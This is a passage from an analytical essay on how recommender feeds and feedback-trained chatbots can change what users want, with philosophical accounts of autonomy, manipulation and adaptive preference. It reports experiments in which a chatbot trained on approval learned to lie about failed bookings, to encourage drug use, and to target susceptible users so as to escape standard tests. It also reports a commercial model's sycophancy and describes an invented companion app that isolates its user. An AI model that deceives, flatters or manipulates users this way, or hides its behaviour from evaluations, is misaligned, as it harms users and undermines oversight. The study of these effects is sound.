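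| Satisfaction by one set of preferences picked as correct | Somebody has to pick, and the system may still push him away from them |
| Benefits that every possible version of him finds at least as good as having no system | Often nothing qualifies |

The example of the reader of news and outrage shows how much it matters which of her preferences we judge by, if we treat her chance of clicking as a measure of her satisfaction. If we judge each item by her preferences at the time she sees it, outrage scores higher than news only after more than five items. If we judge by her final preferences, outrage scores higher after three, because her chance of clicking on it is then 0.55, which gives three items a total of 1.65, against 1.5 for news. If we judge by her initial preferences, news always scores higher.

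Hershock's two fears, which seemed to conflict, correspond to different rows of this table. A system scored on moment-by-moment satisfaction can gain by creating desires. One scored on initial preferences could give a man of sixty-five the values he had at sixteen. Carroll and colleagues point out that if Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when such a system first learned his preferences, and he later began to lose interest, the system would score highest by drawing him back in. An engineer who switched from the first score to the second to avoid creating desires would therefore risk holding people to their old ones.

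Optimising for people's initial preferences doesn't reliably prevent a system from changing people. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who would hate being one. An assistant that served his initial ambition would persuade him to become a poet and keep him writing long after he wished he had done something else.

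These counterexamples show that each score fails in some situations, but a score that fails for Bob might work well in a shop. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously hopeful. They observe that people mostly do an acceptable job of helping friends whose wants are changing, without any theory of whose wishes should count. Choosing a standard is a question for philosophers as much as engineers. But the formal work rules out the idea that the incentive is just a programming oversight that a more careful definition of satisfaction would remove.

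### Chatbots that train on approval

If developers train a chatbot on users' ratings of its answers, a thumbs-up takes the place of a click. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of such training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with a small language model from Meta that had already gone through safety training, and used other language models to play the users. After each round of conversations, they trained the chatbot to produce more of what those users had approved of and less of what they hadn't.

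The researchers tried four kinds of conversation: therapy-like chats, help with bookings, political questions, and advice to people wondering whether to do something harmful for the first time. They had set up the simulated users so that bad answers could win approval. Within a few rounds, the chatbot was encouraging users who wanted to take drugs. It told others that a failed booking had gone through, because they couldn't see the error, and it agreed strongly with users' political opinions, no matter how extreme.

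Most real people would presumably object to a therapist who recommended drugs, so Williams and colleagues next made all but 2 percent of the therapy users reward good advice instead of encouragement. The chatbot learned to tell the two groups apart from background details about each person and gave harmful encouragement almost only to the 2 percent. In the main version, the details hinted that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the result held even without such hints. Targeting scores best because it wins approval from both groups, whereas being honest with everyone or flattering everyone would lose the approval of one group.

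Targeting also makes the problem hard to find. On standard tests for flattery and offensive language, the chatbot with 2 percent susceptible users scored no differently from the original model. Williams and colleagues tried adding safety examples, up to three quarters of the training data. This improved the test scores but did little to stop the harmful encouragement. They also had another model screen out harmful conversations before training. That stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but it then began to talk people out of booking at all.

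No real users took part, and the conversations in these experiments lasted only one or two turns. The results also don't fully match Russell's argument. The therapy users already wanted the drugs, and the users with extreme opinions already held them. The chatbot learned which people would reward which answers, which can do serious harm but isn't the same as changing what they want. The advice to undecided users comes closer. The chatbot played down the drawbacks, more users went ahead, and they gave better ratings afterwards because the simulation let them enjoy it. This has the same structure as the outrage feed, but Williams and colleagues call that part of the set-up unrealistic.

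In one case involving real users, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes had weakened the influence of the primary reward signal. The company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

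By OpenAI's own account, training on approval can make a widely used chatbot worse in ways its makers didn't intend. This only partly supports Russell's argument, because OpenAI was describing the model's behaviour, and a few days of flattery is weak evidence of whether anyone's preferences changed. Experiments on people provide more direct evidence of that.

### Can a short-sighted system do the same?

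Real systems may not plan this far ahead. Recommenders have traditionally aimed at people's current wants, and a feed that optimises only for the next click would never give up a quarter of a session to make someone more partisan. Software designed to plan further ahead may still do it badly. Williams and colleagues also tried training over conversations of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with shorter ones, which they attributed to unstable training.

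The objection is weaker now than when Russell wrote. In 2022 Carroll and colleagues already described a growing trend toward training feeds for long-term engagement, and Kasirzadeh and Evans note that Facebook had begun to adopt reinforcement learning. YouTube's engineers explored optimising over longer periods partly to avoid clickbait, which attracts clicks but loses users' trust over time. Limiting systems to short-term engagement would bring that problem back.

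A short-sighted feed can also change what people want, even though it optimises only for the next click. Suppose a scandal breaks, and the feed in the earlier example happens to serve three outrage items, raising the reader's chance of clicking on outrage to 0.55, above the 0.5 for news. From then on, the feed will serve her outrage every time, and each item will strengthen the taste until it reaches the limit. Similarly, in the 2022 simulation by Carroll and colleagues, the short-sighted feed drew users toward the same preferences as the far-sighted one, but less strongly.

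The best reply to the objection is that selection can produce the behaviour that planning would. Krueger and colleagues demonstrated this with a simple game in which a learner repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, in effect playing against its own past. Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating in the present round, but having cooperated in the previous round earns a whole point more than having defected. A learner that always defects averages minus half a point, and one that always cooperates averages zero. Training that counts only the present round should still produce defectors, and ordinary training did.

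Krueger and colleagues then trained many learners and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner still trained only on the present round. Yet large populations often ended up cooperating, because learners that happened to cooperate had better results and so were copied. In a toy news feed, the same procedure made the simulated readers' interests drift faster and further, but only among the more accurate learners. Moving learners between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier choices, largely prevented this effect in the simple games but didn't work in the news feed.

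Companies do something similar when they run A/B tests, giving different groups of users different versions of a product and keeping the one that performs better. A company might test two versions of the feed, neither of which plans ahead. One serves news, and the other, because of a quirk in its design, serves outrage. The length of the test then plays the role of the planning horizon. The news version wins if the test lasts for three items per reader, but the outrage version wins by 15.25 clicks to 10 if it lasts for twenty. Managers who see only the totals will keep the outrage version without knowing that it won by changing the readers.

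The GPT-4o update went through this kind of selection. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that some testers felt the new model was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because the A/B test results were favourable. Users in those tests liked the new model, which again doesn't mean that it had changed them.

Selection among product versions is also a fairly weak optimiser, at least when there are few versions. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, notes that ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o had received five major updates since its launch. A handful of updates is enough to select for a trait as conspicuous as flattery, but would be much less likely to produce a strategy as intricate as the feed that showed left-wing readers right-wing articles to make them more left-wing.

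## How the origin of a desire can make it a harm or a wrong

Suppose a system changes what someone wants and then gives her what she now wants. She is satisfied, so it isn't obvious what she has to complain about.

In an invented case, Marta, a bookkeeper, has spent most Thursday evenings for years with three friends from her choir. She subscribes to a companion app, a chatbot that plays the part of a friend, so that she has someone to talk to when she can't sleep. The company behind it tests different styles of reply and keeps whichever brings users back most often. In one of the styles it kept, the app takes Marta's side whenever she grumbles about a friend, and tells her the evening will feel long without her whenever she mentions going out. Nobody at the company set out to separate her from her friends, and she doesn't know about the tests. After eight months, she prefers talking to the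 app over seeing her friends. They still invite her on Thursdays, but she has stopped going, and she says she is happier than she has been in years.

### Being worse off and being wronged

Someone who objects on Marta's behalf might mean that the app harmed her, or that the company wronged her by denying her something she was owed. On one definition, a harm leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been, and on another it sets back one of her interests. If a man secretly reads his sister's diary, finds nothing interesting and tells nobody, he wrongs her without making her worse off. A baker who loses customers to a better bakery across the road is harmed, but the new bakery's owner hasn't wronged him.

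The two definitions of harm can also conflict. Suppose Marta's friends had been about to move abroad, and without the app she would have spent the year alone. She is then better off with the app, but it may still have set back her interest in friendship by making her less inclined to look for new friends. Another problem is whether to judge her year by what she wanted before it or by what she wants now.

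Saying that Marta was wronged avoids some of these comparisons, but it requires someone to be responsible for the wrong. If she had given up her Thursdays for long-distance running, she might have lost just as much, but nobody would have wronged her. Her contentment doesn't settle whether she was wronged either. *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982) points out that it may matter that a person gets a fair deal even if he has no particular desire for one.

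### Why satisfaction is a poor measure

The puzzle about Marta is hard only if, as some utilitarians believe, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. Sen and Williams objected that utilitarians treat people as places where satisfaction happens to occur, the way someone adding up a country's petrol consumption treats individual tanks.

Desires can also be satisfied by changing them to fit what people get. Isaiah Berlin observed that if freedom meant having one's desires satisfied, he could make people freer by conditioning them out of any desire he had decided not to satisfy. The same would be true of welfare if it were defined that way. The preface to the 2016 edition of *Sour Grapes*, a study of irrational desires by the political theorist Jon Elster, considers the extreme case, in which people's desires adapt completely to whatever they get. Anything we did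 would then satisfy them, so the instruction to satisfy them would give no guidance. Similarly, if a company's app could make people want whatever it supplied, its satisfaction scores would be no evidence that it was doing them any good.

Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, suspects that preference satisfaction is close to the default measure of good AI among the field's leading figures. His main example is Stuart Russell, who warned about feeds that change their users but who, on Tasioulas's reading, thinks the right action is whatever best fulfils human preferences. Some of Tasioulas's objections concern the harm that satisfying preferences can do to other people, as when enough Roman spectators want to see Christians fed to lions. Marta's case doesn't involve that kind of harm, so his view of well-being is more relevant to it. He thinks well-being consists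 mainly in successfully taking part in worthwhile pursuits, which a government couldn't provide by putting a happiness drug in the water supply.

On this view, Marta's loss doesn't depend on how her preference arose. Friendship is one of the goods Tasioulas lists, and if talking to software isn't friendship, she now has less of it. She would have lost as much if night shifts or laziness had kept her at home. But he also thinks that such goods are often incommensurable, so several very different lives can be reasonable choices without any one being best. If Marta now sleeps better and has started writing songs with the app's help, Tasioulas can say that she has lost something valuable, but he will find it harder to show that her life as a whole is worse.

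Defenders of preference satisfaction can repair their theory by excluding defective preferences. Tasioulas acknowledges that philosophers have tried this, and complains that Russell barely mentions in his book how contested the theory is. Anyone making this repair has to explain what makes a preference defective, and on many accounts that depends on where the preference came from.

### Whether the desire is her own

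The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes autonomy as the capacity to live by reasons and motives that are one's own and not the product of manipulative or distorting forces. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt explained what makes a desire a person's own in terms of how that person's desires are structured. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, another desire. An addict who takes a drug while wishing the craving didn't move him acts on a desire that, in Frankfurt's sense, isn't his own.

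Marta approves of her new preference and thinks it shows that she has stopped trying to please everybody, so the desire is hers by Frankfurt's 1971 account. If she wished that she still wanted to see her friends, she would be in the addict's position, as are many people who resent how much they look at their phones.

But the app may have shaped her approval as well. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, discusses the philosopher Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman who grew up believing that she should obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, and she wishes she didn't have such disobedient desires. Frankfurt's account favours her wish to be obedient because it is a higher-order desire. Yet that wish is the one her upbringing most plainly gave her, and her reluctance to wash the dishes looks more like her own.

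We could require her to have a third-order desire that approves of the second-order one, but her upbringing may have shaped that too, and the same problem arises at every higher level. Frankfurt later required a person to endorse a desire wholeheartedly, which stops the regress. But a thorough enough influence would also produce wholehearted endorsement. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon observed that over twenty-five years Frankfurt's emphasis moved from what makes a desire a person's own to an ideal of psychic health, and it is possible to have one without the other. Frankfurt (2005) wrote that people's ability to stand back from their feelings and judge them is also a threat to their well-being, partly because it makes them less spontaneous. An app that quieted Marta's doubts might do her some good in that respect, whatever means it used.

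Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, looked instead at how a desire develops. He began from the fact that nobody is self-made. (The economist Friedrich Hayek used much the same fact to defend wants that other people have prompted.) For Christman, the task is to work out which influences leave a desire a person's own. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes his three conditions, which in slightly simpler words are:

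1. The person did not resist the development of the desire when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention.
2. Her lack of resistance did not come from anything that inhibits self-reflection.
3. Her reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Suppose someone had shown Marta, two months in, which replies the company was keeping and why. Her preference fails the first condition if she would have been angry and cancelled, however content she is now, and passes if she would have laughed and carried on. The verdict therefore depends on a reaction nobody has observed, although the company could estimate how its users would react by telling a few hundred of them. In *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), his reply to Mele, Christman said he hoped the model would apply to values and character traits as well as desires, which matters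 here because Hershock's claim is about values.

One objection is that people also resist influences that are good for them. A boy who fought every violin lesson at nine may love playing at thirty, and it would be odd to say that his love of music isn't his own. Christman could reply that a nine-year-old's tantrum isn't rational reflection. But if we ask the man at thirty instead, we are asking someone the lessons produced, which is the same difficulty we had with Marta's approval. The account then depends mostly on the second condition, which requires us to distinguish an influence that leaves someone less able to reflect from one that only changes her conclusions. Mele noticed another gap, since Christman's third condition covers only reflection on how the desire developed. Marta might have taken up the app for sensible reasons and since become unable to think clearly about it. Christman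 told Mele that he wanted to require rationality in the present too.

Even a successful account of autonomy does not by itself show that anyone has been harmed or wronged. An addict, for example, may lack autonomy through nobody's fault. To show that someone has been wronged, we need a further premise, such as Kant's view that people owe one another respect because each can govern herself. On that view, a company that deliberately undermined its users' capacity to govern themselves would wrong them even if they enjoyed the result.

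To show that Marta was harmed, we need a link between autonomy and welfare. L. W. Sumner provides one in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), which argues that a person's satisfaction with her life counts towards her welfare only if it is informed and autonomous. Marta's happiness rests partly on her not knowing why the app always takes her side. If she would think differently about the past year once she knew, her satisfaction isn't informed, and her saying that she is happy doesn't prove that the year was good for her. Still, a cheerful victim of deception seems better off than a miserable one. Sumner's requirement is easier to accept as a limit on what we can conclude from Marta's report than as a claim that her pleasant evenings added nothing to her welfare.

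A demanding test of autonomy also has a political drawback. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that autonomy is supposed to protect adults from having other people run their lives for their own good, so any plausible minimum standard has to count most adults as autonomous. If every preference influenced by a feed failed the test, companies would be to blame for a lot, but governments would also have an excuse to ignore what hundreds of millions of people say they want.

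### Wanting what is within reach

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster used this as his model of an adaptive preference, one that a person has because her options were restricted. He held that it forms through a causal process without her awareness, and that this process relieves the frustration of wanting what she can't have. In his essay for Sen and Williams, Elster contrasted this adaptation with character planning, in which someone notices her frustration and sets out to change what she wants. He also distinguished adaptation from manipulation, because the pressure to adapt comes from within the person.

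Philosophers have used the idea of adaptive preferences most in debates about women living in poverty or under oppression. Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, argued that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy. Her list of central human capabilities includes things that many women have not wanted for themselves. Serene Khader doesn't think adaptive preferences have to be irrational or unconscious. She defines them as preferences that are inconsistent with basic flourishing, that form under conditions that don't support it, and that people might give up after examining them and experiencing better conditions (quoted in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of her book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*).

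On both accounts, a person can be harmed even when she gets everything she asks for, because she may still lack what a decent life requires. Preference utilitarians can reply, as *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* (2017) argues, that their critics rely on a questionable idea of what a preference is. A woman who accepts the best of several bad options may still prefer a better one that she hasn't been offered. She is then badly off because her preferences are unsatisfied, and we don't need to call them deformed.

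Adapting one's desires to circumstances is not always a defect either. A dancer with a ruined knee may come to love teaching, partly because she can no longer perform. If she approves of the change after thinking hard about it, it would be strange to accuse her of sour grapes. The difficult cases are again those in which the circumstances that changed a person's preference also changed their judgement of it.

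Adaptive preference is an awkward concept to apply to commerce, because companies usually give people more options. Marta used to be able to see her friends or stay at home, and now she can also talk to the app. Elster argued that if someone wants to do something, and knows she is free to do it or not, then necessity can't have shaped her desire, though some other disreputable process might have. By this test, necessity didn't shape Marta's desire to talk to the app. Her case also fails the second part of Khader's definition, which requires the desire to have formed under bad conditions, unless we count the app itself as one of those conditions.

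Elster tentatively suggested a more exact condition for autonomous preferences. Write $x\,P_1\,y$ if a person strictly prefers $x$ to $y$ when one set of options is available to her, and $x\,P_2\,y$ if she does so when another set is. Then there should be no $x$ and $y$ for which

$$x\,P_1\,y \quad\text{and}\quad y\,P_2\,x$$

A change in someone's options may turn a preference into indifference, or indifference into a preference, but it shouldn't reverse a ranking. Marta's ranking of friends and chatbot reversed when the app became available. But learning can also reverse a ranking, as when someone tries olives and discovers that he likes them. Elster therefore distinguishes adaptation from learning by whether the ranking would revert if the old options came back.

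Suppose the app shut down for six months. If Marta went back to preferring her friends, her ranking would seem to follow whatever was on offer, and neither ranking would carry much authority. If she still preferred the app, she could have learned something from trying both, or she could be addicted, since Elster notes that addiction can be irreversible too.

The concept fits commerce better when we consider other people's choices. If Marta's three friends also took to companion apps, their Thursday evenings together would end. Each of them would have gained an option, but their combined choices would have removed the option of meeting. Like the fox, Marta might then decide that she had never much enjoyed those evenings.

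### Influence that has to stay hidden

When someone is manipulated, the fault lies in what one party does to another. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argued in *Online Manipulation* (2019) that manipulating someone means covertly influencing her decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. If a friend argues with Marta or offers her money, she can weigh the argument or the offer. If he steers her without her noticing, he takes over a decision that was hers to make, which wrongs her even if she likes the result.

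Plenty of influences are hidden only by accident. A beekeeper may have forgotten that a children's book first interested him in bees, but he would go on keeping them if someone reminded him. Colburn therefore calls an influence covert only if it has to stay hidden to explain the preference. He borrows the philosopher Roger Crisp's example of a cosmetics brand whose advertising links it to an unconscious desire for adventure. Crisp thinks the link would look ridiculous if the advertisement told people with a sense of adventure to buy the brand.

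This suggests that companies could test a method by stating it openly and seeing whether it still works. Marta's app would have to tell her, "I agree with you about your friends because users who hear that come back more often." If that would put her off, the influence was covert, and by Colburn's account she didn't decide on her preference for herself. He thinks the fox has the same problem, since the fox couldn't go on believing that the grapes were sour if he knew he believed it only because they were out of reach.

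Someone who learns that a covert influence produced her desire might invent reasons for it that make no difference to what she does, and carry on because the influence still works. Disclosure therefore proves less than Colburn suggests. Following Crisp, he says that she will either find other reasons for the desire or disown it, in which case it becomes an unwanted craving.

Michael Klenk argued in *(Online) Manipulation* (2022) that manipulation need not be hidden. He thought its mark was a kind of carelessness, in which manipulators choose a method because it works and don't care whether it helps the other person see what reasons she has. A father might sigh down the phone that he will manage Christmas on his own somehow, and his daughter might cancel her holiday even though she knows exactly what he is doing. Defenders of the view that manipulation must be hidden could reply that the father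 is hiding the fact that he would be all right. But he might be truly miserable and still be using his misery to get his way.

Klenk's account suits optimisers well. Susser and colleagues are concerned with intended influence, and nobody at Marta's company intended to come between her and her friends. But when the company kept whatever brought users back, it chose its replies for their effect and gave no weight to whether they helped her think. Klenk's account may cover too much, however. A nurse who tells a child jokes before a vaccination picks the jokes because they distract him. Klenk could call this manipulation and add that it is justified. Showing that an app manipulates its users would then not be enough to show that it wrongs them. We would also have to ask what could justify the manipulation, and a small rise in return visits is a much weaker justification than vaccinating a child.

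### The power to settle what others want

Steven Lukes, a political theorist, argued in *Power* (1974) that the "supreme exercise of power" is to get other people to have the desires one wants them to have. This prevents conflict, because people who want what suits the powerful have no grievance. Lukes thought that control of information, the mass media and ordinary upbringing could all shape desires in this way, without the extreme methods of *Brave New World*.

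Lukes defined exercising power over someone as affecting her in a way that goes against her interests, so on his definition it always involves some harm, but whether it is also a wrong is a separate question. He identified people's real interests by what they would choose if they could choose relatively independently. Marta's case counts as an exercise of power if she would choose her friends under those conditions.

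Elster's 1982 essay quoted Lukes and asked how the powerful are supposed to shape their subjects' desires. Elster allowed that rulers can instil beliefs and values that serve them, but only if they aren't deliberately trying to. He also denied that the benefit to the rulers explains why their subjects are content with little. In his view, the subjects adapt because their frustration would otherwise be unbearable, and this happens to suit the rulers.

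Commercial testing weakens Elster's objection. A company can try out thousands of variations and keep whichever works, as in A/B tests of feeds, so it can end up with replies that detach people from their friends without knowing how to do that or wanting to. Elster's rulers had no comparable way to experiment on their subjects. The benefit to Marta's company therefore explains why the app talks to her as it does. It explains her preference less completely, since she also keeps going back because she enjoys being agreed with.

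In *One-Dimensional Man* (1964), the philosopher Herbert Marcuse made a broader charge against consumer society. He called needs false if particular interests in society impose them on people to keep them in their place, and he thought this was true of most of the prevailing needs to relax, have fun and consume in the ways advertisements suggest. Satisfying a false need may be very pleasant, but the need is false because it keeps people from recognising what is wrong with their society and doing anything about it. This is close to Hershock's worry about craving, though Marcuse drew on Marx and Freud instead of Buddhism.

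Marcuse's critics can fairly ask how he knows which needs are false. If millions of people say they enjoy their cars and televisions, he can treat their enjoyment as a sign of how thoroughly society has shaped them, and then nothing they say could count against him. He saw this problem and wrote that only individuals could decide which of their needs were true, and only once they were free to give their own answer. That avoids making Marcuse the judge of everyone else's pleasures, but it leaves nobody able to judge in the meantime. Lukes has a milder form of the same difficulty. In Marta's case, we could at least check by telling her about the tests, giving her some time away from the app, and asking her again.

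### Two changes to Marta's case

The accounts disagree more sharply in two variations of the case. In the first, the company tells Marta about its tests at the start, and she understands and carries on anyway. In the second, she is housebound and has no visitors, the company doesn't tell her about the tests, and she has talked herself into believing that she never liked being with other people.

| Account | Original case | She knows about the tests | She is housebound |
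|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-order approval | The desire is hers | The desire is hers | The desire is hers |
| Historical test | Not hers, if she would have resisted | Hers, if she can still reflect clearly | Not hers, because she deceives herself |
| Adaptive preference | No | No | Yes |
| Manipulation as hidden influence | Yes, if intention isn't required | No | Yes, if intention isn't required |
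| Manipulation as carelessness | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Power against her interests | Yes, if she would independently choose her friends | Yes, on the same condition | Unclear, since the app may be the best company she can get |

Regulators would ask for different things under the two accounts of manipulation. If the fault is that the influence is hidden, a clear notice on the first screen could fix it. If the fault is carelessness, the company would have to change how it chooses replies, perhaps by giving weight to what users say they want from their friendships when they aren't using the app.

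Marta's preference for the app is least free when she is housebound, yet taking the app away would probably make her worse off. Most of the blame for her situation belongs to whoever could have arranged visits or transport and didn't. The company may still wrong her if it exploits her loneliness to keep her talking until three in the morning. But it doesn't wrong her simply by giving her what she wants, even though she wants it partly because she has so little else.

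## The defence of desires that others have shaped

Marta wants to talk to the app largely because using it has made her want to. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith (1958) discussed wants of this kind, for cars and breakfast cereal, in *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*. Economists of the time defended ever higher production on the grounds that people wanted the goods. Galbraith replied that in a rich society production creates many of the wants it satisfies, so those wants cannot justify producing more.

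Galbraith called this the dependence effect and described two forms of it. In the passive form, one family buys a new car and the neighbours start to want one. In the active form, producers advertise. He didn't otherwise mind where a want came from. If demons woke a man every morning with a passion for silk shirts or chamber pots, Galbraith would applaud the effort to find him what he wanted. But if the man had raised the demons himself, and each new shirt stirred them up further, he might wonder whether he needed "more goods or fewer demons".

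Galbraith's bolder conclusion is that goods have no urgency at all if demand for them exists only because someone contrived it. His more careful conclusion is that we can't assume people are better off when production is higher, since they may be exactly as well off as before. Applied to Marta, the careful conclusion implies that her nightly visits are no evidence that the app does her good, but not that the app harms her.

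One of Galbraith's own comparisons shows what is wrong with the bolder version. He imagines a humanitarian who keeps raising money for hospital beds and refuses to notice that the town doctor is knocking down pedestrians to keep the beds full. But a pedestrian with a broken leg needs a bed just as urgently as someone who fell off a ladder, though the doctor deserves no credit for meeting that need. It makes sense to judge the creation of a want and its satisfaction together. A doctor who knocks down a pedestrian and then gives him a bed leaves him worse off. A teacher who gives a child a love of reading and then lends her books also creates the want she satisfies, but she leaves the child better off.

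### Hayek's reply

Hayek answered Galbraith in *The ‘Non Sequitur’ of the ‘Dependence Effect’* (1961). He granted that innate wants probably go no further than food, shelter and sex, and that people learn to want everything else by seeing others enjoy it. But he argued that if being learned made a want unimportant, the whole of human culture would be unimportant.

Hayek's best example is literature. Nobody wanted novels before there were any, and his own taste for Jane Austen and Anthony Trollope was hardly "original with himself", as Galbraith required of urgent wants. Schools set out to give children such tastes, and even employ writers to help. Galbraith also wanted governments to spend more on public services. But people learn to want good schools and parks partly by using them, so the bolder version of his argument would count against those too.

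Hayek then accused Galbraith of implying, without ever using the word, that producers "determine" what consumers want. Hayek agreed that producers as a group help to shape people's wants. But he argued that how far any one producer succeeds depends on what its rivals do and on many other influences, and that the customer still chooses among all the offers. He conceded that Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity" if a producer could decide what consumers will want. He thought no producer could, because even a consumer who faced pressure from only one producer would soon be influenced more by the example of other people.

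The first half of this reply is right, and psychologists have since strengthened it. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) collects evidence that people form preferences while acting on them. For instance, people often value an option more after choosing it, and they favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die. Even asking someone what she prefers can influence her answer. If only preferences free of outside influence counted, nobody would have any that counted.

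It doesn't follow that all influences are equally good. Beliefs have causes too, but we trust a belief about the temperature more if it came from a thermometer than from a fever. Kanwal and Tran themselves ask which kinds of influence are acceptable, and they want people to be able to endorse the results on reflection. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) likewise accepts that people form their preferences socially, and holds that an AI system that assists someone for years would need to tell legitimate changes in her values from illegitimate ones. It adds that there is no obvious way to do this.

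### When one system chooses what a person sees

The second half of Hayek's reply depends on how people come across things to want. He describes a shopper who looks at what his neighbours do and at various displays and catalogues, then picks what he likes best. No single producer arranges what this shopper sees, but a feed does, and it adjusts the selection to how he responds. The feed doesn't have to make him prefer one product to its rivals, because it controls which rivals he sees. On a social network, it also controls which of his neighbours he hears from. Marta's app has even more control, because nobody else takes part in the conversation.

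*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) applies Galbraith's conclusion to such systems. It argues that if people's preferences depend on how a system operates, then satisfying the preferences they reveal "shapes people rather than serving them". The words "rather than" are too strong, because the teacher who lends books both shapes people and serves them.

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) helps state Hayek's claim more precisely. It treats a person's preferences as a compromise among many patterns of social approval and disapproval, much as an election result is a compromise among voters. From the economist Kenneth Arrow's work on voting, it borrows the condition of non-dictatorship, which here means that no single influence decides what the person chooses in every situation. Few users of any app are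 fanatics who give in to one influence every time, so Hayek's claim would seem to hold.

But a system can control the outcome without being a dictator. Suppose a girl is choosing a hobby, and three groups influence her equally:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friends | Climbing | Piano | Chess |
| Parents | Chess | Climbing | Piano |
| Teachers | Piano | Chess | Climbing |

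Whenever she compares two hobbies, she sides with the majority, so she prefers climbing to piano, piano to chess, and chess to climbing. An app can steer her to chess by showing her climbing and piano first. She picks climbing, and when the app then offers chess, she picks that. If the app starts with piano and chess instead, she ends up with climbing, and if it starts with chess and climbing, she ends up with piano. The app adds no influence of its own to any comparison, since her friends, parents and teachers have settled each one, but it can produce any of the three results by changing the order.

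This works only because the influences on her are evenly balanced and she never goes back to a hobby she has rejected. If everyone around her put climbing first, the order would make no difference. So control over what people see gives most power over those who are undecided, and little over Hayek's reader who already loves Trollope. Users are also influenced by their jobs, their families and, often, other apps. Hayek was right that no producer fully determines anyone's wants, and this is probably still true. But he contrasted determining someone's wants with being one influence among many, and a personalised feed can fall anywhere between the two. The closer a feed comes to determining what its users want, the more of Galbraith's conclusion Hayek would have to accept, given his own concession.

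### Fixed tastes and changing prices

Hayek agreed that people's tastes change. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, proposed to do without that assumption. Their title is the Latin maxim that there is no disputing about tastes, which usually means that an argument has to stop once it comes down to a difference in taste. Stigler and Becker instead took it to mean that tastes are like the Rocky Mountains, which nobody argues about because they will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. On this view, an economist who sees someone's behaviour change should look for a change in prices or incomes rather than say that her tastes have changed.

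The method depends on a wide sense of "price". In their theory, people don't ultimately want goods. They want things such as health, social distinction or the appreciation of music, and they produce these for themselves out of goods, time and skill. For music, the amount of appreciation $M$ depends on the hours spent listening, $t$, and on the listener's accumulated skill, $S$:

$$M = M(t, S)$$

Suppose a woman values an hour of her time at \$12. As a beginner she gets one unit of appreciation from an hour of Bach, so a unit costs her \$12. After a few years of listening she gets three units an hour, and each costs \$4. She now listens to more Bach because appreciation has become cheaper, though her taste for it has not changed. With heroin, the price of euphoria rises instead, because each dose uses up some of the user's capacity for euphoria and the next unit takes more of the drug. If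 he is unwilling to give up much euphoria as its price rises, he will take more and more heroin and get less and less euphoria.

Stigler and Becker explain differences between generations in the same way. When the world changes permanently, older people alter their habits less than young people do, even if both have the same tastes. Older people have skills suited to the world before the change, and fewer years to benefit from learning new ones.

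Against Galbraith, they argue that advertising changes what people believe they are getting. If $p$ is the price of a product and $g$ is the amount of the thing the buyer really wants that he thinks each one provides, then the price that matters to him is

$$\pi = \frac{p}{g}$$

Suppose a pair of running shoes costs \$60, and an advertisement persuades a buyer that it provides 50% more prestige than he had thought. Then $g$, the number of units of prestige he expects from each pair, rises from 1 to 1.5, and the price of a unit falls from \$60 to \$40. He buys the shoes, but his taste for prestige has not changed. Stigler and Becker add that his new belief may be correct or incorrect.

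A field experiment on a film recommender gives this account some support. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, followed more than 1,000 users of MovieLens, a non-commercial site that recommends films but doesn't show them. They took the 750 films the site ranked highest for each user and divided them at random into three groups. The site could recommend films from the first group. The researchers only asked users what they expected of films in the second, and left the third alone. Over six months, users watched 1.2 percent of the films in the third group. Being asked about a film raised that figure by 0.2 percentage points, and having it recommended raised it by 1.8 percentage points.

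So recommendations did much more than make people aware of films. When users had been very unsure about a film, a recommendation moved their expectations towards the site's prediction and led them to look up more details, as Stigler and Becker would expect. The results are also consistent with Hayek's view, since users still passed over the great majority of the films in the recommended group. But Aridor and colleagues measured people's beliefs about films, not their tastes, so the experiment can't show that tastes stayed the same. MovieLens also had no reason to mislead anyone. If people move their expectations towards whatever a site predicts, a site that earned more from some films than others could exploit this.

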